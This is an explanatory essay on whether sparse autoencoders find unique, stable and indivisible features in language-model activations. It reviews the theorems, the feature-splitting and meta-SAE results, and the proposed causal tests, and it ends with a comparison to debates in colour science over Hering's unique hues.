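The recovery principle assumes that, for any two features, each is sometimes active without the other. This fails for a hierarchy, in which a "dog" feature might be active only when a "pet" feature is too. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A large enough SAE then has one feature that is active on nearly the same inputs as the parent and one for each child.

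This theorem is about when features are active, because the directions are no longer unique. Let the direction for "pet" be (1, 0) and the one for "dog" be (0, 1), with strengths 1 and 2. Their sum is (1, 2). But so is

2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.5, 1)

This second description has a different direction for "dog", but both features are active on exactly the same inputs as before. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes on simulated hierarchies. When they matched features by activity, on average between 92% and 99% of an SAE's features had a match in every larger SAE. Matching by direction instead gave 62% for the smallest SAE and up to 92% for larger ones.

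Their model also suggests why a parent feature might disappear as an SAE grows and later return. Suppose an SAE has room for only a few directions to describe cats and dogs:

| Directions | What the SAE learns | Active for a cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a mixture of pet, cat and dog | 1 |
| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | 1 |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | 2 |

With only two directions, no single feature is active for both animals, so "pet" is split between them. A third direction makes it possible to recover "pet". But if "pet" always has the same strength as whichever of "cat" or "dog" is active, the two combined directions describe everything exactly, so there is no reason to add a third. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the strengths vary relative to one another.

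### Without exact linearity

Theorem 1 doesn't show that any real model satisfies its premises. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that its conclusion is strong enough to be taken as evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Which part of the result fails depends on which premise is false.

Under the postulate, activations are exact sums, but real SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained. Small random errors need not rule out uniqueness. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) studies when a dictionary remains unique and stable despite noisy signals, and the recovery principle also allows for some error.

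Systematic departures from linearity are more serious. Under the postulate, for example, no two activations can point in exactly opposite directions, because a non-negative sum of at most 2K atoms would then be zero, violating the condition on directions. Activations therefore cannot form a continuous circle centred on the origin, although Peng and colleagues show that the non-negative strengths of twelve month features can trace a loop for the dates of the year.

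Zhou and Klindt give a reason to expect nonlinear representations in models with too few dimensions. In their classification tasks, the best network represents the task-relevant information linearly if it has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on. With fewer, the best representation is generally nonlinear. When the labels depended on eight dimensions, nonlinear networks did better than linear ones when both had two, four or six dimensions, but both were almost perfect with eight or ten.

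They also prove that sparse features can be recovered when they outnumber the dimensions, but only if the labels depend on a few combinations of those features and the network has room for all of these combinations. The result doesn't apply if a language model lacks room for everything that would help it predict the next word, which is the usual explanation for superposition.

### Without every combination

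Language models never encounter most combinations of features. For example, a text can't be both entirely in Korean and entirely in Finnish. Theorem 1 doesn't apply if such combinations are missing, but the atoms may still be unique. The direction for "tree" can be found by intersecting the planes it spans with just a few different partners.

The recovery principle requires only that no feature depends on the presence of another, which is a much weaker condition than richness, where every combination must occur. Even this weaker condition can fail in an ordinary network. The neuron described earlier adds its own direction when "German" and "physicist" are both active, which creates a feature that never occurs without those two. The theorem for hierarchies doesn't cover this case either, because the new feature has two parents.

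### With the wrong sparsity level

The recovery principle assumes that the SAE uses the right K, which nobody knows for a real model. If K is too small, the SAE has to merge features. If it is too large, competitors such as t − 0.5s become possible. In simulations with eight active features, Peng and colleagues tried SAEs with 1 to 32 active directions and found that K mattered but didn't have to be exact. When far too few directions could be active, features often changed which inputs they responded to as the SAE grew, even if their directions stayed the same.

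Many SAEs penalise the sum of the strengths instead of fixing K, and this penalty can favour combinations over atoms. If s and t are perpendicular and both have strength 1, the penalty is 2 when they are described separately but only 1.41 when a single direction along s + t is used. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that with an unlimited dictionary, this penalty leads to a separate direction for every ray of data from the origin, including rays that are combinations of atoms. Peng and colleagues' definition of a dictionary, which ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce, prevents this when K is at least 2, because s, t and s + t can't all belong to the same dictionary.

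### With features that always occur together

If a tree and a sidewalk always appear together in the same proportion, the data contain only their sum, and no method can separate them. "Sidewalktree" is then the atom for those data, but it would stop being one if a tree appeared alone. If the proportion varies but neither ever appears alone, the data determine the plane containing the two directions but not the directions themselves. Any two directions in that plane with all the data between them would describe the data.

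Features that are merely correlated are easier to separate. Dorrell studies which features are stable, meaning that no small change to them would lower the training loss. Two features are stable if each sometimes reaches both ends of its range while the other is inactive, however strong their overall correlation. They are unstable if they are never inactive together and their directions are close.

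Dorrell also shows that under the usual penalty, an optimal dictionary never has a feature that is active only while another is. A parent feature and its child therefore can't remain separate, however large the SAE. Peng and colleagues predict that a large enough SAE will recover both, but the two results are compatible because they fix the number of active features and don't penalise their strengths. Dorrell concludes that feature splitting is probably not evidence that networks lack hierarchies, since the training objective would split hierarchical features anyway.

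## Whether sparse autoencoders find stable and indivisible features

If a model's activations are sums of atoms, then by Theorem 1 their shortest exact dictionary is unique. Two SAEs trained on the same activations should then share many features, even if the SAEs differ in size, and their features shouldn't be divisible into smaller ones. Researchers have tested these predictions on real models, with conflicting results.

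*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. It argues that the features SAEs find are neither complete nor atomic.

### Features that split

Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary when they train it. Increasing the size often splits a broad feature into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as plain text. A larger SAE instead had separate base64 features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

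*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bart, Michael and Patrick) describes a similar case in the language model GPT-2 small. An SAE with 24,576 features had one for the word "talk". An SAE with 49,152 features had seven, including separate ones for "talk" as a noun, at the start of a sentence, and in phrases like "let's talk about".

When a feature splits, at least one of the two dictionaries must contain features that aren't atoms, but it isn't clear which. The small SAE may have merged seven atoms into one feature, or the large SAE may have combined a single atom for "talk" with various atoms for grammar.

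### Stitching two dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries more systematically by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call SAE stitching. Suppose an activation contains some property at strength 2. If the small SAE has no feature for it, the squared error is 4, and adding the larger SAE's feature removes that error. If the small SAE already reconstructs the property correctly, adding another feature for it doubles the reconstructed strength to 4 and creates a squared error of 4.

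A feature that lowers the error is therefore novel, and one that raises it duplicates something the small SAE already has. Leask and colleagues call the duplicates "reconstruction latents", where "latent" means an SAE feature.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" sorts the features of a larger SAE by direction, because testing every combination would take too long. A feature counts as novel if its cosine similarity to every direction in a smaller SAE is below 0.7, because features below this threshold tend to lower the error when added individually to the smaller SAE. The paper uses eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 directions, all trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, and two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 and 32,768 directions. For the Gemma SAEs, it lowers the threshold to 0.4.

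Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 were novel compared with the SAE half its size, and adding them all to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. One of these features responds to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar directions in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error was 22% higher than on other inputs, compared with 13% higher for the larger SAE.

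So small dictionaries leave some things out entirely, rather than just describing them coarsely. This isn't evidence against atoms, since the recovery principle predicts that a small SAE will contain only the most common atoms.

Some of the reconstruction latents resembled several features of the smaller SAE at once, which is harder to reconcile with the idea of atoms. The larger SAE seems to have combined these features instead of splitting them, as if it had replaced "blue" and "square" with "blue square". The sparsity penalty rewards such combinations, as in the earlier red car example.

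The threshold may leave other combinations undetected. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular, the direction halfway between them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just enough to count as a match. An equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel.

### A dictionary of a dictionary

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations directly by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE reconstructed each direction from a dictionary of only 2,304 entries, using four on average. Each entry was therefore used in about 85 directions on average, so the meta-SAE could reconstruct them well only by learning what many features have in common.

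Their best-known example is a feature for Albert Einstein. The post by Bart and colleagues lists its parts with their strengths:

| Part | Strength |
|---|---|
| science and scientists | 0.31 |
| prominent figures | 0.30 |
| cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 |
| electricity and energy | 0.20 |
| words starting with a capital E | 0.19 |

The parts make sense, but they leave out much of the original direction. If the six parts were perpendicular, strengths of this size would account for only 37% of the original direction's squared length. Across all features, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variation, which is still far more than expected by chance. The best four of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

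The decompositions also carry information about meaning. Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the description of the whole feature from five options. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

Most of the parts the meta-SAE found resembled features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced its directions with the nearest ones from smaller SAEs and retrained its encoder, it did only slightly worse. They conclude that features in large SAEs are often combinations of features in small ones.

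The Einstein feature shows that a feature can be partly a combination of other features and still add something to them. Its highest similarity to any feature in the SAE with 3,072 directions is 0.39, so the stitching rule would class it as novel. Bart and colleagues acknowledge that it contains more than these parts, and that the remainder may be unique to Einstein or may itself be decomposable. The neuron for German physicists described earlier shows how such a remainder could arise.

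### Are the parts more basic?

Bart and colleagues warn that the meta-SAE's features are not necessarily more basic than the features they reconstruct. For example, "Albert Einstein" is arguably a finer category than "man", and may be the more suitable unit for some purposes. They don't claim to have found indivisible features, and they point out that a meta-SAE as large as the original dictionary would learn the same features again.

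A commenter on the post objected that one could train a small, lossy meta-SAE even on an ideal dictionary. One reply was that its directions would have no shared structure for the meta-SAE to find. Geometry supports this reply. If three directions are perpendicular, their average explains no more of their total squared length than any one of them does, so using a shared part gains nothing. The meta-SAE's success does show that the directions are related.

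But directions can be related without one being part of another. For example, the directions for the days of the week lie on a circle, and a meta-SAE trained on them could reconstruct each one from a few neighbours. Similarly, a model might place the directions for scientists near one another because it often treats scientists alike, without building each direction from a "scientist" atom.

One way to test whether the parts are real is to change them one at a time. Bart and colleagues tried this informally with Tokyo and Paris, which each had their own feature in the GPT-2 SAE. Swapping the whole Tokyo feature for the Paris one made the model favour France, French, Europe and the euro when completing sentences about Tokyo. They then tried every combination of the two cities' parts. One combination made the model favour French and the euro while still placing Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

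This separation was far from clean. Before the edit, the model gave "Japan" over 300 times the probability of "France", and afterwards it still gave it up to three times the probability. The successful edits changed the currency alone, the currency and language, those two and the country, or all four, so the attributes couldn't be adjusted independently. In one case, the part that moved Tokyo to France was a feature for words ending in an "-us" sound, which is hard to reconcile with the parts being components of meaning.

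### Different seeds and random transformers

An SAE's training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the atoms are unique and training finds them, the seed shouldn't matter. Peng and colleagues cite two studies that found it does, including Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025).

Leask and colleagues seem to disagree, since they found that 94% of features in their GPT-2 SAEs had a match with similarity above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size. But their rule lets several features share one match, so a rule that pairs features one-to-one could give a lower figure. Agreement may also depend on the model and the dictionary size.

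Disagreement between seeds wouldn't refute the atomic theory, because training can stop at different imperfect dictionaries even when the best one is unique. But the theory does suggest that features active on many inputs should reappear when the seed changes. If these common features were as unstable as rare ones, that would be a good reason to doubt the theory.

SAEs may also find convincing features in a model that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found that automatic interpretability scores were often similar to those for trained transformers. Even a random transformer starts each token from its own vector, so an SAE can find a feature for "Paris" without the network having learned anything about Paris.

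An SAE feature with a clear meaning may reflect the text used to produce the activations rather than anything the model learned. The same could be true of a feature that many SAEs share, because they were all trained on activations from similar text. Running the stability tests on an untrained network would show how much agreement between SAEs to expect from the text alone.

### Features that persist

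Peng and colleagues offer the strongest reply to these doubts. Using data from 90 million texts, they trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 directions on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, which programs can use for tasks such as finding similar texts.

They paired features from different SAEs one-to-one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their directions. A feature was persistent if it had a match in every larger SAE. In the SAEs with 4,096 directions, 72.6% of features were persistent for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model. When they instead matched features by the correlation between their activity, with the same threshold, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

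They also trained SAEs with 16,384 directions on different collections of text. One pair, for example, separated datasets built from Wikipedia from those that weren't. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across pairs of collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components, for which the median was 1%.

These results are hard to explain if SAE features are arbitrary. In thousands of dimensions, random directions almost never reach a cosine similarity of 0.7. More common features were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. Larger SAEs kept about as many broad features as smaller ones while adding many narrow ones. By contrast, groups formed by k-means, a standard clustering method, only became smaller as their number grew.

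Still, a cosine of 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, is a loose standard for calling two directions the same. Suppose one SAE has a direction for 2 × pet + cat and another has one for 2 × pet + dog, where the three components are perpendicular and equally long. The cosine between the two directions is 0.8, so they count as a match even if one is active only for cats and the other only for dogs. Matching by activity avoids this problem, which makes the figures of 60% and 66% more convincing.

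A feature's matches in different SAEs may also not match each other. Its match in the SAE with 8,192 directions and its match in the largest SAE can be about 91 degrees apart if they lie on opposite sides of the original direction. A stricter test would require all the matches to match each other.

The number of matching features can depend heavily on the threshold. When Peng and colleagues compared the largest SAEs for the two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, about 11,000 features (8% of each dictionary) matched by activity at a threshold of 0.7, and about 27,000 (21%) matched at 0.5.

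About 70% of 4,096 features is fewer than 3,000, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. Nobody yet knows how many of the other 98% would persist in an even larger SAE. The theory doesn't predict a percentage, because it doesn't specify the constant in the recovery principle. The results support the claim that SAEs find a stable core of common features, but they don't show whether the rest of the dictionary consists of indivisible features.

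### Parents that vanish and return

The atomic theory also predicts that a large enough SAE will contain both broad features and the narrower ones they seem to split into. Peng and colleagues tested this with labelled hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species. At every level, the average match between each label and its best-matching feature was highest in one of the two largest SAEs.

In some cases, a broad feature disappeared and came back. The table follows the feature for the prefix "a" in the Gemini model and shows how many inputs with each two-letter prefix activated it:

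| SAE size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" replaced the broad feature on most of those inputs. The largest SAE had both the narrower features and the broad one.

However, the SAEs also differed in how many features they allowed to be active. The two smaller ones in the table allowed 32, and the largest allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones, the effect disappeared. They suggest that feature splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. This fits the theory, which requires the right number of active features. So a larger dictionary alone may not recover a lost parent feature.

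It also suggests a reply to the Einstein example. Peng and colleagues call an SAE direction that mixes several atoms a molecule. On this view, the Einstein feature may be a molecule that formed because the SAE had too few active features, about 42 on average, to represent Einstein's properties separately.

They found molecules in their own smaller SAEs. For example, a feature in the 4,096-direction Gemini SAE responded to the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers and some kinds of mathematics. Its direction was close to a weighted sum of separate features for these topics in the largest SAE.

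Leask and colleagues explain features of a large SAE as sums of features from a small one, while Peng and colleagues do the reverse. Neither kind of sum shows which features are more basic, because an equation that expresses one direction in terms of others can often be rearranged to express one of those others instead.

The overlap between directions gives some support to Peng and colleagues. The median cosine similarity between directions for letter prefixes fell from 0.144 in the SAE with 32,768 directions to 0.008 in the largest SAE. If the same holds for most features, a meta-SAE trained on the largest dictionary would find little shared structure. That experiment would directly test whether the Einstein result was an artefact of too few active features.

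### Scoring dictionaries against a definition

Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the right kind of SAE identifies representational atoms almost perfectly. They score each candidate dictionary on fidelity and stability. Fidelity is R², the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary reproduces. Stability measures how close a single dictionary comes to meeting the coherence bound. Despite its name, it doesn't compare SAEs with one another.

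Because one unusual activation or one pair of similar directions can violate the bound, they ignore the most extreme cases. For a share q between 0 and 1, let K_q be the number of active directions that a share q of activations don't exceed. Let μ_q be the overlap that a share q of pairs of directions don't exceed. Stability is the largest q for which

μ_q < 1/(2K_q − 1)

For example, if 90% of activations use at most 10 directions and 90% of pairs overlap by less than 0.05, stability is at least 90%, because 0.05 is below 1/19 (about 0.053).

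Neurons scored high on fidelity, since an MLP block's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons write, but low on stability. Public SAEs were generally more stable but less faithful. For Gemma 2 2B on Wikipedia text, averaged over six layers, the scores were:

| SAE | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Public (Gemma Scope, 65,000 directions) | 75.5% | 67.4% |
| ReLU | 75.5% | 85.6% |
| TopK (50 active) | 88.7% | 39.3% |
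| JumpReLU | 94.9% | 98.4% |
| BiJumpReLU | 97.3% | 99.8% |

BiJumpReLU, which Hu and colleagues designed, keeps a reading only if it is above a learned positive threshold or below a learned negative one. It had the best average on both scores in all eight combinations of model and dataset, which included two image generators. The comparison with public SAEs is somewhat unfair, because those SAEs learned from general text, while Hu and colleagues trained their own on the kind of data used in the test. BiJumpReLU also allows negative strengths, although the formal definition of atoms requires non-negative ones.

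The more serious problem is that the TopK SAEs' stability scores are only 2 to 4 percentage points higher than random directions would get. A TopK SAE with 50 active directions has the same K for every activation, so its stability is the share of pairs of directions whose overlap, or absolute cosine, is less than 1/99. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, about 37% of random pairs meet that threshold, and the trained SAE scored 39%. The same calculation gives 45% for Gemma 2 9B and 48% for Qwen3.5-9B, whose TopK SAEs scored 49% and 51%.

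A dictionary of random directions could match BiJumpReLU's stability score of 99.8% if about that share of activations used no more than eight of the directions. The stability score therefore depends largely on how few directions are active. Doing well on both stability and fidelity is harder, because random directions would fail on fidelity, but a dictionary that memorises its data could still do it.

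Hu and colleagues' SAE for Gemma 2 2B had about 221,000 directions and only 300,000 training activations per layer. For the comparison with HowNet, it had 147,000 directions for about 123,000 activations, enough to give every activation its own direction. A dictionary that did this would reconstruct each activation perfectly with K = 1, and the bound would then require only that overlaps be less than 1. It would get perfect scores on both measures without finding any parts.

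There is no direct evidence that the SAEs memorised their data in this way, and testing them on activations outside the training set could help to rule it out. But some of the other findings are also consistent with memorisation. Most of HowNet's basic meanings matched a combination of more than six atoms, and the search can use the same atom for several meanings. Meanings that applied to more words took more atoms to match, as one would expect if each atom covered only a handful of words.

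Hu and colleagues also found that more stable dictionaries had more consistent features, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of dataset, model and SAE type. They sampled ten features at each site and looked at up to ten inputs that activated each one. They scored each feature by the largest share of these inputs that fitted a single concept. A feature that responds to very few inputs can easily score well, whether or not it is an atom.

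### Training features to resist decomposition

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, uses a meta-SAE to change the dictionary instead of just examining it. The main SAE and the meta-SAE take turns training. The meta-SAE learns to rebuild the main SAE's directions, and the main SAE incurs a penalty for each direction that is easy to rebuild:

penalty = exp(−‖d − d̂‖²/σ²)

Here d is a direction in the main dictionary, d̂ is the meta-SAE's copy of d, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the copy gets worse. With σ² = 1 and directions of length one, the penalty is 1 for a perfect copy and 0.37 if the copy is the zero vector.

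Levinson tested this on layer 20 of GPT-2 large, with 20,480 directions in the main SAE and 1,800 in the meta-SAE. In the best configuration, the average absolute correlation between features' activity was 7.5% lower than in an ordinary SAE. The features were also slightly easier to describe. When a language model used a description of each feature to tell real examples from altered ones, its average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although only 51.6% of features improved. The reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

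The improvement in correlation may be smaller than it looks. The ordinary SAE used for comparison had an average correlation of 0.00227, but four other ordinary SAEs averaged about 0.00215. Compared with those, the reduction would be only about 2%. A stronger penalty also raised the correlations, which doesn't fit Levinson's statement that the effect grows steadily with the penalty.

The individual examples are easier to interpret. The ordinary SAE had one feature for the word "too", while the new one had separate features for "too hot" and "me too". In Gemma 2 9B, the method separated edible cookies from web cookies. Levinson treats the Gemma results only as a sign of the effect's direction, because the SAEs hadn't finished training. But the new features for "too" were no easier to describe, scoring 0.68 and 0.17 on the description test, compared with 0.73 for the feature they replaced.

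The penalty changes the SAE's dictionary but leaves the model unchanged. If a model builds its representation of Einstein partly from a direction for "German", an SAE that avoids decomposable directions may hide that part. Levinson recognises a version of this problem, and suggests that too strong a penalty forces directions apart even when their similarity reflects real structure in the data.

### The missing causal test

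The evidence so far mostly concerns how well dictionaries describe activations and how closely they match one another. A dictionary could do well on both even if the model never used its directions separately. A high score based on a definition of atoms wouldn't show separate use either, because it measures how well the dictionary meets that definition.

Peng and colleagues' results are especially hard to connect to a model's computation because the vectors they studied are the final outputs of embedding models. No later layers use those vectors, so researchers can't check whether the features act as units in later processing. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions on the residual stream next.

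A causal test would start with two dictionaries that reconstruct a language model's activations equally well but disagree about a feature. For example, one might have a single direction for Einstein, while the other combines directions for "German", "scientist" and other parts. Researchers would weaken only the "German" part, as in the test described earlier, and check whether only some of the model's answers about Einstein change. For comparison, they would also have to split the Einstein direction in arbitrary ways and weaken those parts, making changes of the same size, because any large enough change might affect some answers more than others.

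If the named parts had separate effects across many contexts and the arbitrary ones didn't, that would be good evidence that the model uses the named parts. The same approach could test persistent features. If a feature in a small SAE and its match in a large one are the same atom, changing either should affect the model's predictions in the same way, and the two effects should agree more closely than the effects of changing two arbitrary directions 46 degrees apart.

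The Tokyo experiment comes closest to such a test, but its successful edits came from searching every combination of parts for one pair of cities in a small model. The test would be stronger if researchers chose the parts in advance and predicted which answers each should change.

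## How colour science inferred primitive hues from missing blends

In the 1870s, the physiologist Ewald Hering claimed that four hues are primitive, partly because people never report certain blends. One could make the same argument about a language model whose output never describes blends, and 150 years of tests in colour vision show how that argument has held up.

### Unique and binary hues

A unique hue is one that looks unmixed. Unique red, for example, looks neither yellowish nor bluish. Orange is a binary hue, because it looks both reddish and yellowish. On the usual account there are four unique hues (red, yellow, green and blue), and every other hue looks like a blend of two of them. Matthen notes in *Unique Hues and Colour Experience* that most people need only a little practice to pick out their own unique hues fairly consistently.

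"Blend" here refers to how a colour looks, not how it was made. Red and green light combine to make yellow, but yellow looks neither reddish nor greenish. Arstila, in *What makes unique hues unique?*, compares this to a warm bath, which doesn't feel like a mixture of hot and cold water even if you filled it that way. So if orange is binary, the experience of seeing it must include both redness and yellowness.

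### Hering's argument

Hering's reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. People can describe every hue with the words "red", "yellow", "green" and "blue", used singly or in pairs.
2. They describe some hues as reddish yellow or greenish blue, but none as reddish green or yellowish blue.
3. If redness and greenness came from two independent processes, some lights would activate both, and people would see reddish green.
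4. Redness and greenness are therefore opposite states of a single process, which can't be in both states at once. The same goes for yellowness and blueness.
5. A hue looks unmixed when one process is balanced and the other isn't. Two processes with two states each give exactly four such hues.

Mixing lights seems to support the idea of opposite hues. *Geometry of color perception* quotes D. H. Krantz's description of adding more and more green light to a reddish light. The redness fades until it disappears, and then greenness replaces it. At the point where the light is neither reddish nor greenish, it may look yellowish, bluish or colourless.

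One can write each hue as two numbers. The first is positive for red and negative for green, and the second is positive for yellow and negative for blue. Orange is then (1, 1), purple is (1, −1) and unique yellow is (0, 1). This scheme can't represent reddish green, because a number can't be both positive and negative.

But the same would be true if we turned the axes by 45 degrees, so that one ran from orange to blue-green and the other from purple to yellow-green. No hue is both orange and blue-green. The missing blends may show that hues come in opposites, but they don't show which opposites are basic. For that, Hering needed people's impression that red is unmixed and orange isn't.

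Careful observers disagreed about such impressions. Arstila writes that Hermann von Helmholtz, Hering's main rival, held that all colour sensations are simple. The philosopher Franz Brentano thought that green looks like a blend of blue and yellow.

In 1957, Leo Hurvich and Dorothea Jameson used hue cancellation to quantify Hering's theory. To measure how blue a light looks, an observer adds yellow light until the blueness is gone. Arstila objects that these experiments begin by finding each observer's unique hues and so assume that those hues are special, when one could just as well cancel purple with lime.

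### Opponent processes in the brain

The eye has three kinds of cone, which respond most strongly to long (L), medium (M) and short (S) wavelengths. Further along the visual pathway, some cells compare the signals from L and M cones, and others compare S with L and M together. These cone-opponent cells looked at first like Hering's two processes.

The cone-opponent axes don't match the unique hues, however. Malkoc, Kay and Webster (2005), in *Variations in normal color vision. IV. Binary hues and hue scaling*, found that red lies near one end of the L–M axis but blue-green lies near the other. Yellow-green lies close to one end of the S axis, and purple fairly near the other. The axes are therefore closer to the boundaries between some colour categories than to their centres. For example, whether a colour looks more blue or more green depends roughly on whether it excites the S cones more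 or less than the background does.

Researchers have also looked for the unique hues deeper in the brain. Matthen describes two promising results from 2008, both in monkeys. One team found cells with the right sensitivities in the relay station between eye and cortex. Another found groups of cells in the cortex that favoured red, green and blue, but yellow only weakly. According to Arstila, the second team later largely accepted that monitor distortions might explain its result. *A neural signature of the unique hues* (2017) claims to have found a marker in humans, using colours matched for lightness and saturation.

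For *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026) scanned ten people while they rated how much redness, yellowness, greenness or blueness they saw in spirals coloured with each person's own four unique hues and four binary ones. In and around the visual area hV4, similar hues produced similar activity whichever quality people were rating. Patterns resembling Hering's scheme appeared in frontal and parietal areas, which didn't respond selectively to colour during passive viewing, and these patterns changed with the task. Hering's categories may therefore belong partly to the act of judging colours, although this evidence comes from a conference poster on only ten people.

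### Whether people treat unique hues differently

If binary hues are built from unique ones, we might expect people to agree more about the unique ones. Malkoc and colleagues asked 73 students to find their best example of each of eight hues. To find red, for instance, the students repeatedly judged whether a colour was too purple or too orange. The table gives the distance between the most extreme choices for each hue, in degrees around a hue circle based on the cone-opponent axes.

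| Unique hue | Range of choices | Binary hue | Range of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 44.5° | Orange | 48.3° |
| Yellow | 28.8° | Yellow-green | 73.5° |
| Green | 43.9° | Blue-green | 26.6° |
| Blue | 59.1° | Purple | 60.7° |

The average range is 44 degrees for the unique hues and 52 for the binary ones, but people agreed most about blue-green, which is binary. Distances also depend on how the colour circle is drawn. Malkoc and colleagues found no consistent advantage for unique hues on a second colour chart, where distances better match how different colours look.

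Their other test is more direct. If orange is a blend of red and yellow, someone whose red and yellow are both unusual should have an unusual orange too. But people's choices of red and yellow were poor predictors of their choice of orange, and the other binary hues were no easier to predict. Some of this could be noise, since the same people's choices of purple in two sessions had a correlation of only 0.39.

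Other evidence that the four unique hues are special has weakened. In hue scaling, people describe a colour by percentages, such as 60% green and 40% blue, and they find the four unique hues natural to use. Arstila cites an experiment by Bosten and Boehm (2014) in which people did just as well with teal, purple, orange and lime, and the choice of words shifted the hues they picked as unique. *Variation of Saturation Across Hue Affects Unique and Typical Hue Choices* (2019) found that people's choices of all four unique hues shifted towards more saturated samples. Of 110 languages surveyed, only 38% had separate words for all four hues.

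These results remove most of the independent support for the claim that the four hues are primitive, though they don't disprove it. The claim now depends heavily on how colours seem to people who already use Hering's categories.

### Reports of reddish green

Some people do report seeing the missing blends under unusual conditions. In *On seeing reddish green and yellowish blue*, Crane and Piantanida (1983) showed observers a red stripe next to a green one and kept the image of the border fixed on the retina as their eyes moved. A border fixed in this way fades from view, and the colours spread across it. The whole region could then look both red and green.

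The result was controversial, and some observers had seen only patches or fine textures of the two colours. Billock, Gleason and Tsou (2001), in *Perception of forbidden colors in retinally stabilized equiluminant images*, suspected that the two sides had differed in brightness for those observers. They matched the two sides' brightness for each of seven people, including two of the researchers. Five saw a gradient from red to green with a large region that seemed to be both. Four sometimes saw a uniform mixture in which red and green were as clear as red and blue are in purple. When the two sides differed strongly in brightness, people mostly saw speckles.

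Billock and colleagues also proposed another reason why people normally don't see reddish green. In their model, separate groups of cells signal red and green, and whichever is more active suppresses the other. If something disables this competition, both can be active at once. The model fits classic hue-cancellation data well, but it has nine adjustable coefficients for how the cells interact, and nobody knows what would disable the competition. Even if the model is unproven, it weakens Hering's inference from the missing blend to a single red-green process, because two competing processes could also prevent the blend.

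Livitz, Yazdanbakhsh and colleagues (2011), in *Perceiving Opponent Hues in Color Induction Displays*, ran their experiment without an eye tracker. They put a red diamond on a purple background, which makes the diamond look greener by contrast. By adjusting the colours, observers could change the diamond's appearance from green to red. In separate tasks, they marked where they started or stopped seeing redness and where they started or stopped seeing greenness. If the two hues exclude each other, the range where observers see redness can't overlap the range where they see greenness.

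About 70% of observers had overlapping zones; 21 of them saw diamonds made of coloured lines and ten saw solid ones. In a version without the purple background, almost everyone had a gap between the zones, where the diamond looked yellow, so the overlap is less likely to have come from observers judging faint redness and faint greenness too generously. When the researchers later asked for descriptions, about two-thirds of those with an overlap called the colours in the middle reddish green or reddish-yellowish green.

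It is still unclear whether these people saw a single colour or one coloured layer through another, as when you look at a red object through green glass. Four of the seven observers in the 2001 experiment sometimes described something like this layering. Livitz and colleagues argue that this explanation would require an additional transparent layer, for which they have no evidence, but they accept that their data can't rule it out. Hering's claim that people don't see reddish green remains a good description of ordinary vision, but it is much less certain that it is a strict limit on colour experience.

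### A circle with no primitive hues

Arstila distinguishes two structures that hues might have. In a unique/binary structure, four hues are basic and the rest are blends of them. In a similarity structure, hues are only more or less similar to one another, and they form a circle on which no point is more basic than any other. A language model's representations of the days of the week form much the same kind of circle.

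A similarity structure can explain the missing blends without any primitives. Suppose people choose red, yellow, green and blue as landmarks because these are far apart and have convenient names, and describe any other hue by the two nearest landmarks. Red and green are never the nearest two, because yellow lies between them on one side of the circle and blue on the other. Brentano might have seen green as a blend because it wasn't one of his landmarks. If someone adds orange as a landmark, "reddish yellow" should also disappear, since every hue between red and yellow would be reddish orange or yellowish orange. Arstila reports having experiences of this kind.

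This explanation doesn't easily account for English speakers, who have a common word for orange yet readily describe it as reddish yellow. Arstila could reply that having a word isn't enough to make a hue a landmark, but then the theory needs an independent way to tell which hues are landmarks. Reports of reddish green would also be hard to explain, because no point on the circle is close to both red and green.

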